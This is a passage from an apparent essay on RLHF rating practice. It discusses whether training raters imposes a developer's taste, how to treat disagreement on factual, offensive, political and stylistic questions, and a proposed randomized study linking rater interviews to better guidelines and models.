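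The usual reply is that some rating tasks are about facts. Whether an AI gave the right dose of a medicine does not depend on the rater's taste, so teaching raters to check the dose doesn't override a preference. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* accepts this for facts but proposes different treatment for other questions. Raters judging what is offensive should represent the community, and their disagreements are part of what the developer wants to know. On politically controversial questions, a representative group should have some authority over the answer. For style, developers may reasonably have raters follow the company's preferences.

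I find the reply convincing for facts such as doses and dates, but whether an answer is "helpful" also depends on taste. Asking raters about each part of helpfulness separately makes it clearer where the developer is imposing a standard, although someone still has to decide how much each part counts. A developer can also have a few untrained raters judge the same pairs as the trained ones. If the two groups disagree mainly on factual questions, and the trained raters are right more often, the training has probably made raters more accurate. Disagreement over poems probably means that the training has changed whose taste the labels reflect.

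### From interviews to a better model

A limited search in December 2026 found no study that covered the whole process, from interviewing raters to revising their task to training a better AI model. The evidence covers parts of this process separately, and much of it comes from surveys, tweets and a driving game.

Researchers could test directly whether interviews lead to better guidelines by randomly assigning raters to one of three versions: the original, one that experts revised without interviewing raters, and one revised after interviews. Because any careful rewrite might help, comparing the two revised versions would show whether interviews are worth their extra cost. The researchers would train a reward model and then an AI system on each group's labels, using the same pairs of answers and the same number of judgments for every group.

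The researchers would also need a measure of quality from outside the three groups, since a model trained under one set of guidelines may look best to raters who follow those guidelines. For factual questions, specialists could check the answers. For advice, the researchers could ask recipients some weeks later whether it had helped.
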